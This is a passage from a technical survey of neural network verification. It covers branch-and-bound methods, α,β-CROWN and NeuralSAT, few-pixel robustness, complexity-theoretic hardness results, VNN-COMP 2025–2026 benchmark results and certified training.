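The choice of which input to divide also matters. At δ = 0.16 in the example, x1 runs from 0.44 to 0.76 and x2 from 0.04 to 0.36. Dividing x1 at 0.6 gives triangle bounds of 0.03 and 0.11, which complete the proof. Dividing x2 at 0.2 gives 0.19 and −0.01, so one half must be divided again. The simplest of Bunel and colleagues' methods divides the input with the widest range, but here the two ranges are equally wide. A better version estimates the bounds from each possible division and picks the division whose worse half has the highest bound. Here it divides x1. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu properties, this rule cut the number of subproblems about tenfold.

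With 784 inputs, the estimate takes a lot of computation and each division achieves less. Dividing every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes. For image classifiers, Bunel and colleagues therefore developed a rule for choosing which ReLU to split. The rule scores each unstable ReLU based partly on how strongly it affects the margin and on the height of the triangle's top edge at z = 0, which is −ul/(u − l). A single backward pass through the network scores all of them.

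The tests used a small MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs and queries that a mixed-integer solver could answer within 100 seconds. Dividing inputs solved only some of these queries. Splitting on ReLUs in a fixed order, with the tightest available bounds, solved none because calculating the bounds took too long. The new splitting rule, with looser bounds, performed at least as well as the mixed-integer solver. The solver was slightly better on the hardest queries for this network, probably because the rule's scores become less reliable after many splits. The rule also did poorly on artificial networks with highly correlated ReLUs. In those networks, fixing one ReLU changes the bounds on many others, which the scores do not account for.

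Current tools also split inputs, ReLUs or both. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, according to its developers' description in Kaulen and colleagues. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once.

### Tunable bounds on a GPU

In Bunel and colleagues' experiments, linear programming was the main bottleneck on large networks. α,β-CROWN replaces most of it with bound propagation, which consists largely of matrix multiplications that a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many subproblems at once. The tool tightens the bounds by adjusting two sets of numbers, α and β.

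The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. Suppose the margin is h − 0.5z + 0.2, with z between −1 and 1. Replacing h with αz gives a lower bound of 0.2 − |α − 0.5|. This bound is −0.3 when α is 0 or 1, but 0.2 when α is 0.5, and a positive bound proves the property. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes that, for other activation functions too, the line that fits one node best may not give the best final bound. α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so the proof is sound even if the tuning stops early.

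The β values represent the splits. In the active case of the example at δ = 0.16, plain bound propagation replaces h2 with z2 but ignores the condition z2 ≥ 0. It then puts A's score at 0.08 or more, the value at (0.44, 0.36), where z2 is actually −0.2. To include the condition, the verifier subtracts β·z2 from the score, with β ≥ 0. This can only lower the expression where z2 ≥ 0, so any lower bound on the new expression is also valid for the score in the active case. With β = 1, the expression becomes

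x1 − x2 − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1 − 2·x2,

which is at least 0.28. The lower bound on A's score therefore rises from 0.08 to 0.28 without a linear program.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) introduced this method and found it up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming. Its bounds were also generally tighter than those of typical linear programs. Those programs keep the bounds l and u for the hidden ReLUs fixed, while α,β-CROWN can tune the hidden-layer bounds together with the final one. Stopping the search early turns the tool into an incomplete verifier.

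Later versions of α,β-CROWN add cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but the relaxation may violate. On smaller networks, the tool can also pass its tuned bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

Clip-and-Verify, the developers' main addition in 2025, removes parts of a subproblem that the bounds have already proved safe. In the example at δ = 0.16, the margin is at least 0.8125·x1 − 1.1875·x2 + 0.04. This bound is zero or less only in a corner of the region, where x1 is below 0.477 and x2 is above 0.334. In that corner, x1 + x2 is always less than 1, so h2 is inactive and the margin is at least 0.03. Clipping therefore proves robustness without splitting on h2. In 2017, Planet could achieve a similar effect by including the violation among the constraints when it tightened each node's bounds, but it had to solve two linear programs per node. The α,β-CROWN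 team reports that clipping cut the problem size and the running time by more than half each on one group of control problems.

### Learning from failed cases

NeuralSAT, like DeepCDCL, records a clause that explains why a subproblem was safe, while plain branch and bound keeps no such record. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, based NeuralSAT on the design of an SMT solver. NeuralSAT's theory solver uses relaxed bounds to check whether the ReLU states chosen so far still allow a violation.

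Suppose the theory solver finds that no violation is possible when ReLU 3 is active and ReLU 7 is inactive, whatever the other ReLUs do. NeuralSAT can then store the clause "ReLU 3 is inactive or ReLU 7 is active", which excludes a quarter of all combinations of states. If the search later makes ReLU 3 active in another branch, the clause forces ReLU 7 to be active without a split. NeuralSAT can also restart with a different order of splits, keeping the clauses it has learned.

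Shorter clauses are more useful because they exclude more combinations. A clause that involves ten ReLUs excludes only one combination in 1,024. Planet also learned clauses, and it shortened them by using a linear program to find how much the constraint for each chosen ReLU had to be relaxed to remove the contradiction. If a constraint needed no relaxation, its ReLU had not contributed to the contradiction, and Planet could leave it out of the clause.

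De Palma and Urban's tool, FaVeX, finds which pixels a label depends on. This takes many robustness queries on the same image, with different sets of pixels allowed to change, and FaVeX carries branches over from one query to the next.

### Changes to a few pixels

All of these searches allow every input to change a little. An attacker may instead change a few pixels by any amount. The L0 distance counts the changed pixels. If an attacker can change any five of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, there are about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of pixels to consider.

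*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He et al., 2026) applies branch and bound to these sets. Each subproblem has a set of focus pixels and a level. With a budget of four pixels and a level of two, for example, at most two of the changed pixels can be outside the focus set.

FocusBranch uses bound propagation to get a linear lower bound on the margin, then calculates how much changing each pixel could reduce that bound. Suppose the bound is 0.6 for the original image, the attacker can change two pixels, and four pixels could reduce the bound by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The two largest reductions bring it to −0.1, which is inconclusive. If the third pixel is the only focus pixel and the level is one, at most one other pixel can change. The largest total reduction is 0.4 + 0.1, which leaves a positive bound of 0.1. The same holds for the fourth pixel. Only one of the six possible pairs, the first and second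 pixels, still needs checking.

FocusBranch has two ways to split an inconclusive subproblem. If the focus set has as many pixels as the level, it creates a new subproblem for each pixel it could add to the set. If the focus set is larger, it divides the set into smaller, overlapping ones. At level two, for example, it can replace {1, 3, 7, 8} with {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, because every pair from the original set appears in at least one of them. Before the search, FocusBranch tests a sample of subproblems at each level to estimate which starting level would be fastest. If the bound is still inconclusive when it has fixed all the pixels that can change, it passes the case to a mixed-integer solver.

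Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks, using 100 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and 10 colour images from CIFAR-10. With five pixels allowed to change, it proved robustness for 87.2% of the candidate queries on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier. These proofs cover changes of any size to five pixels, but a faint change to the whole image would need a separate query under L∞.

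## How hard is the problem in the worst case?

Every complete verifier described so far can face an exponential number of cases on some queries. Results from complexity theory imply that, for ReLU networks, almost certainly no algorithm can always avoid this, even for networks with a single hidden layer and for very small regions.

### P, NP and coNP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time never exceeds some fixed power of the size of its input, such as the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve, including linear programming. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, though finding the certificate may take far longer.

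The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula such as

(A or B or not C) and (not A or not B or C).

Each bracket is a clause of three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting A and C to true and B to false works, and this is easy to check. But with n variables, there are 2^n assignments to search.

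A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a reduction from 3-SAT to another problem shows that the other problem is NP-hard. A reduction is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns any 3-SAT formula into an instance of the other problem with the same answer. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists (P ≠ NP).

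Deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is in NP, because a counterexample is quick to check. Deciding whether the network is robust there is the same question with the answers swapped, so it is in coNP, where every "no" has a short certificate. An algorithm that decides one question decides the other in the same time. A solver can prove that a network is not robust by giving a counterexample, but unless NP and coNP are equal, which few researchers expect, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any format.

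### A certificate that might be too long

Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Their argument for membership in NP used the input itself as the certificate. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out that the inputs are real numbers, and that the argument did not show that, whenever a suitable input exists, at least one can be written down in polynomial time.

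They closed the gap by using a different certificate, which records the state of each ReLU in one bit. Once the states are known, linear programming can determine whether a counterexample with those states exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, added that a linear program with rational coefficients always has a short optimal solution if it has an optimal one. A short counterexample therefore exists whenever any counterexample does, so the certificate that Katz and colleagues chose was sound after all.

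### Turning a formula into a network

For the other half of the claim, Katz and colleagues reduced 3-SAT to a network query. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small groups of nodes called gadgets:

- **Negation** computes 1 − x.
- **Clause** computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), where the q's are the values of the three literals. The result is 0 if all three are 0. If at least one is 1, the result is exactly 1, because the ReLU removes any excess.
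- **Conjunction** adds up the outputs of all m clauses, and the query requires the total to be m.

In the example, A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1 give literal sums of 1 and 2. Both clause gadgets output 1, so the total is 2, as required.

This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but a linear constraint can only confine an input to a range such as 0 to 1. Katz and colleagues therefore attached one more gadget to each input,

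max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

with ε a very small number, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass this test.

The gadget fails as printed. With x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, both terms are max(0, −0.4), so the output is 0, which is in the allowed range. The output is largest at the two ends, where it equals ε, and Sälzer and Lange note that every x from 0 to 1 satisfies the constraint when ε is at most 1/2. If every input is 0.5, every literal is also 0.5, whether or not it is negated. Each clause then sums to 1.5 and outputs 1, so the query is SAT for every formula, including contradictory ones.

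Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2

and required it to equal 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so the output is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. At 0.5 it is −0.5. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired the gadget in another way in an extended version of their paper, though the gap in the membership argument was still there. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself, only the published proofs.

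### One hidden layer is enough

A natural hope is that the hardness comes from depth or from elaborate output constraints. Sälzer and Lange showed that it does not, by merging the gadgets into a network with a single hidden layer and a single output:

y = (sum over all variables of |x − 1/2|) − (sum over all clauses of max(0, 1 − the clause's literal sum)).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs. With inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and it is 0 only if every clause has a literal sum of at least 1. The output can therefore reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In the three-variable example, the input (1, 0, 1) gives the maximum, 1.5.

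They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from three values (one negative, one positive and zero). The weights and biases of ordinary trained networks are at least that varied.

### Does this cover a small region around one input?

The 2017 reduction does not show that local robustness is hard to verify in the worst case. Its inputs range over the whole box from 0 to 1, and its query restricts several outputs to prescribed ranges instead of comparing two scores. Local robustness is a special case of that general query, and a special case can be easier.

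The one-layer network is much closer to a local robustness problem, since its input box is the L∞ neighbourhood of radius 1/2 around the point where every input is 1/2. Suppose label B's score is y and label A's score is the constant n/2. At the centre, A scores n/2 and B scores 0. B's score can equal A's somewhere in the box, which counts as a violation, exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A smaller radius does not make the worst case easier, because larger first-layer weights, with biases to match, can give a change of 0.001 in an input the same effect that a change of 1/2 had before.

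*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and one output keeps that output at or below a threshold over a given set of inputs. This holds for any set that contains an open set, including a ball of any positive radius.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves that verifying local robustness itself is coNP-complete for ReLU networks and the L∞ distance. The hardness proof uses an infinite radius, which the paper's definition allows, so the threshold theorem is better evidence of hardness for small regions. The L1 version is also in coNP. The proof of membership does not work for L2, because the limit on the distance is no longer linear, but Wurm gives a reduction showing that L2 is at least as hard as the other two. If the network has no ReLUs, the L1 and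 L∞ versions are in P.

### Networks with few inputs

These reductions need one input per variable, so they leave open whether a network with only five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, is easy to verify. Having fewer inputs does help. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches state along a flat boundary in the input space. With two inputs, the boundaries are straight lines, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than the 2^100 combinations of states. The network is linear on each piece, so a verifier could check the pieces one at a time.

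For d inputs and ℓ layers (counting the output layer) with at most w ReLUs each, the number of pieces grows at most like w^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to show that enumerating the pieces takes polynomial time when d and ℓ are both fixed. But the exponent can be large. For an ACAS Xu network, with 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, the bound gives 50^30, or about 10^51. This is far smaller than 2^300, but still far too many pieces for any computer to enumerate.

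Froese and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If it holds, plain enumeration is close to the best possible algorithm. It is therefore very unlikely that any algorithm can keep d out of the exponent, so that extra inputs multiply the running time by some factor without raising the power.

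Depth is a separate source of hardness. With no limit on the number of layers, deciding whether a network ever outputs a positive number is NP-hard even for a network with one input. Making the layers narrow does not remove the hardness. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves coNP-completeness for networks only four nodes wide that run repeatedly on their own output, up to a given number of steps.

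### Approximate answers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, for the L1 distance, it is hard to find even a guaranteed fraction of the largest safe radius. They started from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element.

In the simplest version of their network, each input is 0 or 1 and represents a set. x0 is all zeros, and changing an input to 1 chooses its set. Each element has a gadget, built like the clause gadget, that outputs 1 if at least one chosen set contains the element. The network's answer changes only when every gadget outputs 1, so the L1 distance to the nearest counterexample is the number of sets in the smallest cover. A further construction extends this to inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1.

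Earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to approximate set cover within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of elements. Weng and colleagues extend this result to networks, with n as the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons the factor is about 9, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a ninth of the true radius for every such network. The proof counts one neuron per element, but the network for continuous inputs also needs neurons for the sets and for taking maxima, so the constant 0.99 may not be exact, though the growth is still logarithmic.

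Froese and colleagues proved that even approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Such an approximation, however large the factor, would still distinguish a maximum of 0 from a positive one, and making that distinction is already NP-hard.

Good approximations are still possible on particular networks. On small networks, Weng and colleagues obtained bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact distances computed with Reluplex.

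### Are the hard networks just freaks?

The networks in these proofs have exact, coordinated weights that no training run would produce. If the difficulty of verifying them depended on that exactness, adding a little random noise to the weights would remove the difficulty. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method, which is slow on some contrived problems but fast on average once their numbers are slightly perturbed.

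Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested this idea with a reduction from 3-SAT. It is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian builds a network with one hidden layer whose maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. With 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if every assignment leaves a tenth of the clauses false, so checking whether the output can exceed 190 distinguishes the two cases.

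Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 on every weight and bias then shifts the output by at most about 5.4 on average, less than the 10 needed to change the answer. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the argument still holds for larger formulas, and the chance that noise changes the answer shrinks exponentially as the formula grows. If an exact verifier were fast on average over the noise for every starting network, it would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

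Soltanalian's theorem rules out imprecise weights as an explanation of why typical trained networks might be easy to verify. Soltanalian does not claim that these networks are hard to verify.

The weights may be known only within some tolerance, for instance because the hardware is inexact. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) finds that verification then becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

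### What follows for practice

No known verifier is sound, complete and runs in polynomial time on every network. If P ≠ NP, which remains unproven, no such verifier can exist.

The worst-case theorems reveal little about how hard any one network is to verify. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that exact mixed-integer verification was fast on networks trained with a particular relaxation in mind and much slower on normally trained ones, even though both are instances of the same NP-complete problem.

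The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide to a query's worst-case difficulty than the number of neurons. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, since a solver can try every combination of their states. Only unstable ReLUs count towards that limit, so a query with ten of them needs at most 1,024 linear programs, even if the network has a million stable ones. With 50, the maximum rises to about 10^15, too many to solve one by one.

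## What has verification cost in practice, from 2017 to now?

Worst-case theorems cannot predict how long a particular query will take, so the evidence comes from timed experiments. In 2017, some queries about a single ACAS Xu network ran for more than a day. By 2026, the leading verifiers answered the same queries in seconds, though on much more powerful hardware.

### Reluplex in 2017

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight queries and recorded the time for each query, up to a limit of four hours. In each query, the solver had to find an input at which one chosen score reached a fixed value, and such an input always existed.

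| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 9 seconds for seven queries, 93 for the other |
| Gurobi | 3 | About 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| CVC4 and Z3 | 0 | None |

On the three queries that Gurobi solved, it was faster than Reluplex, so Reluplex's advantage came from the queries that required splitting. The test contained no UNSAT queries, which usually take longer.

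Realistic safety properties took Reluplex far longer. Katz and colleagues tested ten of them, some on nearly all of the 45 networks and others on just one. The 166 queries that Reluplex finished took about 877,000 seconds (ten days) in total, an average of almost an hour and a half per query. Another five queries timed out. Times varied widely between properties. Property 4 took about five minutes per network, while property 6 took 50 hours on a single network.

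### Why some robustness queries took so much longer

Katz and colleagues also timed local robustness checks at five inputs on one ACAS Xu network, with five L∞ radii for each input. The table gives the times in seconds for three of the inputs.

| δ | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57 (UNSAT) | 1 (UNSAT) | 6 (UNSAT) |
| 0.025 | 609 (UNSAT) | 53 (UNSAT) | 221 (UNSAT) |
| 0.05 | 24 (SAT) | 99 (UNSAT) | 1,331 (UNSAT) |
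| 0.075 | 239 (SAT) | 436 (UNSAT) | 4,344 (UNSAT) |
| 0.1 | 135 (SAT) | 863 (UNSAT) | 14,560 (UNSAT) |

At point 5, increasing the radius tenfold made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. A larger box leaves more ReLUs unstable, and each one can double the number of cases. It also loosens the bounds, so the solver has to split further before it can rule out a branch. The time still grew more slowly than the volume of the box, which increases 100,000-fold with five inputs.

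At point 1, Reluplex found a counterexample within 24 seconds at δ = 0.05 and could stop. At δ = 0.025 there was no counterexample, so it had to rule out every branch, which took 609 seconds. Points 3 and 5 took much less time at that radius. Point 1 was probably harder because its robustness ends between 0.025 and 0.05, so the smallest margin at 0.025 may be close to zero, and loose bounds cannot show that such a small margin is positive.

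The time needed to find a counterexample also depends on luck. The counterexample at radius 0.05 is also valid at 0.075 and 0.1, yet Reluplex took 239 and 135 seconds to find one at those radii.

The runs with the variant property, in which no score may change by ε or more, fit the same explanation. At point 1, with δ fixed at 0.018, Katz and colleagues found that the property fails for ε = 0.02 and holds for ε = 0.03. The proof at 0.03 took 38,161 seconds (more than ten hours) on one machine. At the same ε, the other four points took between 400 and 934 seconds. Where the property held for all three values of ε, the proof was faster at the largest than at the smallest. At point 5, for example, the time fell from 1,479 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 934 at 0.03.

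With five machines, one for each label, the long proof at point 1 took 9,145 seconds, about a quarter of the time. The slowest of the five queries took all of those two and a half hours, so more machines would have helped only if the solver could also split that query.

At the time, Katz and colleagues put Reluplex's limit for local robustness at networks with several hundred nodes.

### The annual competition

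Since 2020, verifiers have competed every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run all the tools on the same queries, using rented machines of equal cost. Related queries are grouped into benchmarks. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, according to Kaulen and colleagues. There were 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

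The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools from 11 teams. It had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries and 6 extended benchmarks with 245, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

The designers of each benchmark set a time limit for every query. The limit was 20 seconds for a set of small sentence classifiers, 116 seconds for ACAS Xu and an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. DeepSafe's experiments allowed 12 hours per region. A tool earns the same points for a correct answer regardless of speed, so the ranking measures how many queries a tool can decide within the limits. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100, and the others score in proportion.

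Teams can choose a machine with a GPU or one with more processors. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with an Nvidia A10G GPU and 32 virtual processors, and the other three ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

The table shows results from the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) |
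| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) |

α,β-CROWN's win in 2024 was already its team's fourth in a row, as Wyllie (2024) notes in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, so 2026 made it six. Vibecheck came close in its first year. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines several established techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU.

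SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool. It runs an attack, tries to prove the property with bound propagation, and stops if neither works, without splitting the problem into smaller ones. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which suggests that most proofs in the competition require splitting. The proportion is probably lower in ordinary use, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the queries that simple bounds could settle.

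Marabou's team contributed one of the benchmarks, but Marabou did not compete in 2025 or 2026, so the competition results do not show how it compares with the current leaders.

Scores from different years are not comparable either, because the benchmarks and the competing tools change. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year. They also want to reduce tuning. Many teams adjust their tool's settings for each benchmark, so a user who lacks the expertise to do this may get worse results.

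### ACAS Xu nine years later

The ten ACAS Xu properties from 2017 are still part of the competition. Properties 1 to 4 now apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 queries. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186. Vibecheck took about ten minutes in total, and spent more than five seconds on only about a dozen queries. One of the hardest queries took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds and Vibecheck 18.1 seconds.

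The comparison is most direct for the six properties that apply to a single network. The 2026 results appear to list the queries in the same order as the properties, and the table relies on that order.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19,355 seconds | 5.9 seconds | UNSAT |
| 6 | 180,288 seconds | 8.4 seconds | UNSAT |
| 7 | Timeout | 1.5 seconds | SAT |
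| 8 | 40,102 seconds | 1.3 seconds | SAT |
| 9 | 99,634 seconds | 4.8 seconds | UNSAT |
| 10 | 19,944 seconds | 4.6 seconds | UNSAT |

Property 7 is that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex could not determine whether this was true in 2017, and it turns out to be false.

Vibecheck was between 3,000 and 32,000 times as fast as Reluplex on the five properties that both tools decided. Better algorithms account for only part of this speedup, because Reluplex was a proof-of-concept program and Vibecheck ran on a modern GPU. The 2026 times also exclude startup time, which was 1.7 seconds for Vibecheck and 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN.

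nnenum, a tool that ran without a GPU, gives a better idea of how much the algorithms contributed. It proved property 6 in 36.4 seconds on 64 virtual processors. Even if it kept all of them busy, it used only about 2,300 seconds of processor time. If Reluplex ran on one processor, it used 77 times as much. Processors have also become faster since 2017, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

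These properties cover larger regions than a typical robustness query, and the competition did not repeat the five-point robustness test from 2017. The speed-up for robustness queries could therefore be different.

### The largest networks

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Each colour photograph it classifies has 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG16 benchmark, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

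However, some of the 18 properties let only one pixel vary, while others let every pixel vary. If few pixels can change, most of the network's 138 million parameters act on values that barely change, and most ReLUs are stable. The result shows that the tools can load and bound a network of this size, but it is weak evidence that they could prove robustness for VGG16 at the radii common in tests on smaller classifiers.

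Other large networks in the competition have very few inputs. The networks in one benchmark have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, but only two inputs. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved all 32 queries about them. By contrast, α,β-CROWN solved only 80% of the queries about two image classifiers with fewer than 4 million parameters but 3,072 inputs.

### Queries that still time out

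α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 of the 3,373 regular queries. Six image-classification benchmarks account for 199 of these.

| Benchmark | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 seconds |
| Fully connected classifiers | 25 | 127 | 28 | 30 seconds on average |
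| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 seconds |
| Networks trained for verification | 27 | 11 | 22 | 6 minutes on average |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 36 | 9 | 8 minutes |

The proportions in the table do not apply to ordinary test images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a basic bounding method could verify. The networks trained for verification come from a benchmark that deliberately includes queries α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds.

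No tool proved robustness for any of the traffic-sign queries. These networks use the sign function to replace most values with +1 or −1. Even counterexamples were difficult to find. α,β-CROWN found 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. A likely reason is that the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its gradient cannot guide the search.

How hard a query is can depend on the tool. On one of the networks trained for verification, Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds for a query that α,β-CROWN left undecided.

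### What makes a query expensive

On a given network, a larger radius slows a proof down mainly by making more ReLUs unstable. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, tests the effect of unstable ReLUs without changing the radius. It rewrites a network so that some stable ReLUs become unstable while every input still gives the same output. The property and its answer also stay the same, but the query is harder to solve.

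The 2026 competition included 120 queries, some original and some rewritten by ReluSplitter. The rewritten queries had three times the original time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, NeuralSAT solved 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. Networks that make identical decisions can thus differ in how hard they are to verify.

Deeper networks take more computation to verify because the bounds for each layer depend on the bounds for the layer before. Suppose a layer turns two values, u and v, into u + v and u − v, with biases that keep both ReLUs active. If u and v can each vary by δ in either direction, interval bounds allow each result to vary by 2δ. A second layer of the same kind turns u + v and u − v into 2u and 2v, which can each vary by only 2δ, but interval bounds give 4δ because they are computed as if u + v and u − v varied independently. The bounds are twice as wide as they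 should be after two such layers and 32 times as wide after ten.

Linear bounds avoid this error because they keep u and v as variables. But they introduce a new error at every unstable ReLU, and the weights of later layers can magnify it. None of the competition's benchmarks varies depth alone, so we can't tell from the results how much of the computation is due to depth.

Verification tools can practically divide the input region when a network has two inputs, but not when it has the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. For images, they have to split on ReLUs instead, so the amount of computation depends more on how many ReLUs are unstable.

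Finally, a property that only just holds takes a lot of computation to prove, because the closer the smallest margin is to zero, the tighter the bounds the verifier needs to show that it is positive. This pattern appeared at point 1 in 2017, and faster computers do not remove it.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

An engineer can reduce the computation needed for verification by using certified training. This reduces the network's error on the training images, as ordinary training does, and also reduces an upper bound on the error over the whole neighbourhood of each image.

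The bound often comes from interval bound propagation. The width of an interval depends on the absolute values of the weights, so training favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. Fewer intervals then contain zero, so more ReLUs are stable. But the same pressure makes it harder for the network to distinguish similar images, which lowers its accuracy.

A method called MTL-IBP balances the two aims. It minimises

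(1 − w) · (error on an input found by an attack) + w · (interval bound on the error),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. A larger w makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

The standard measure of success is verified accuracy, also called certified accuracy: the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness at a given radius. A radius of 1/255 is one brightness level out of 255. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used MTL-IBP to train six convolutional networks that he describes as state of the art, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues include the results.

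| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

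On CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour images in ten classes, the best network has a verified accuracy of 66% for changes of up to 2/255. At 8/255 the best figure is about 35%, and ordinary accuracy also falls by more than 25 percentage points.

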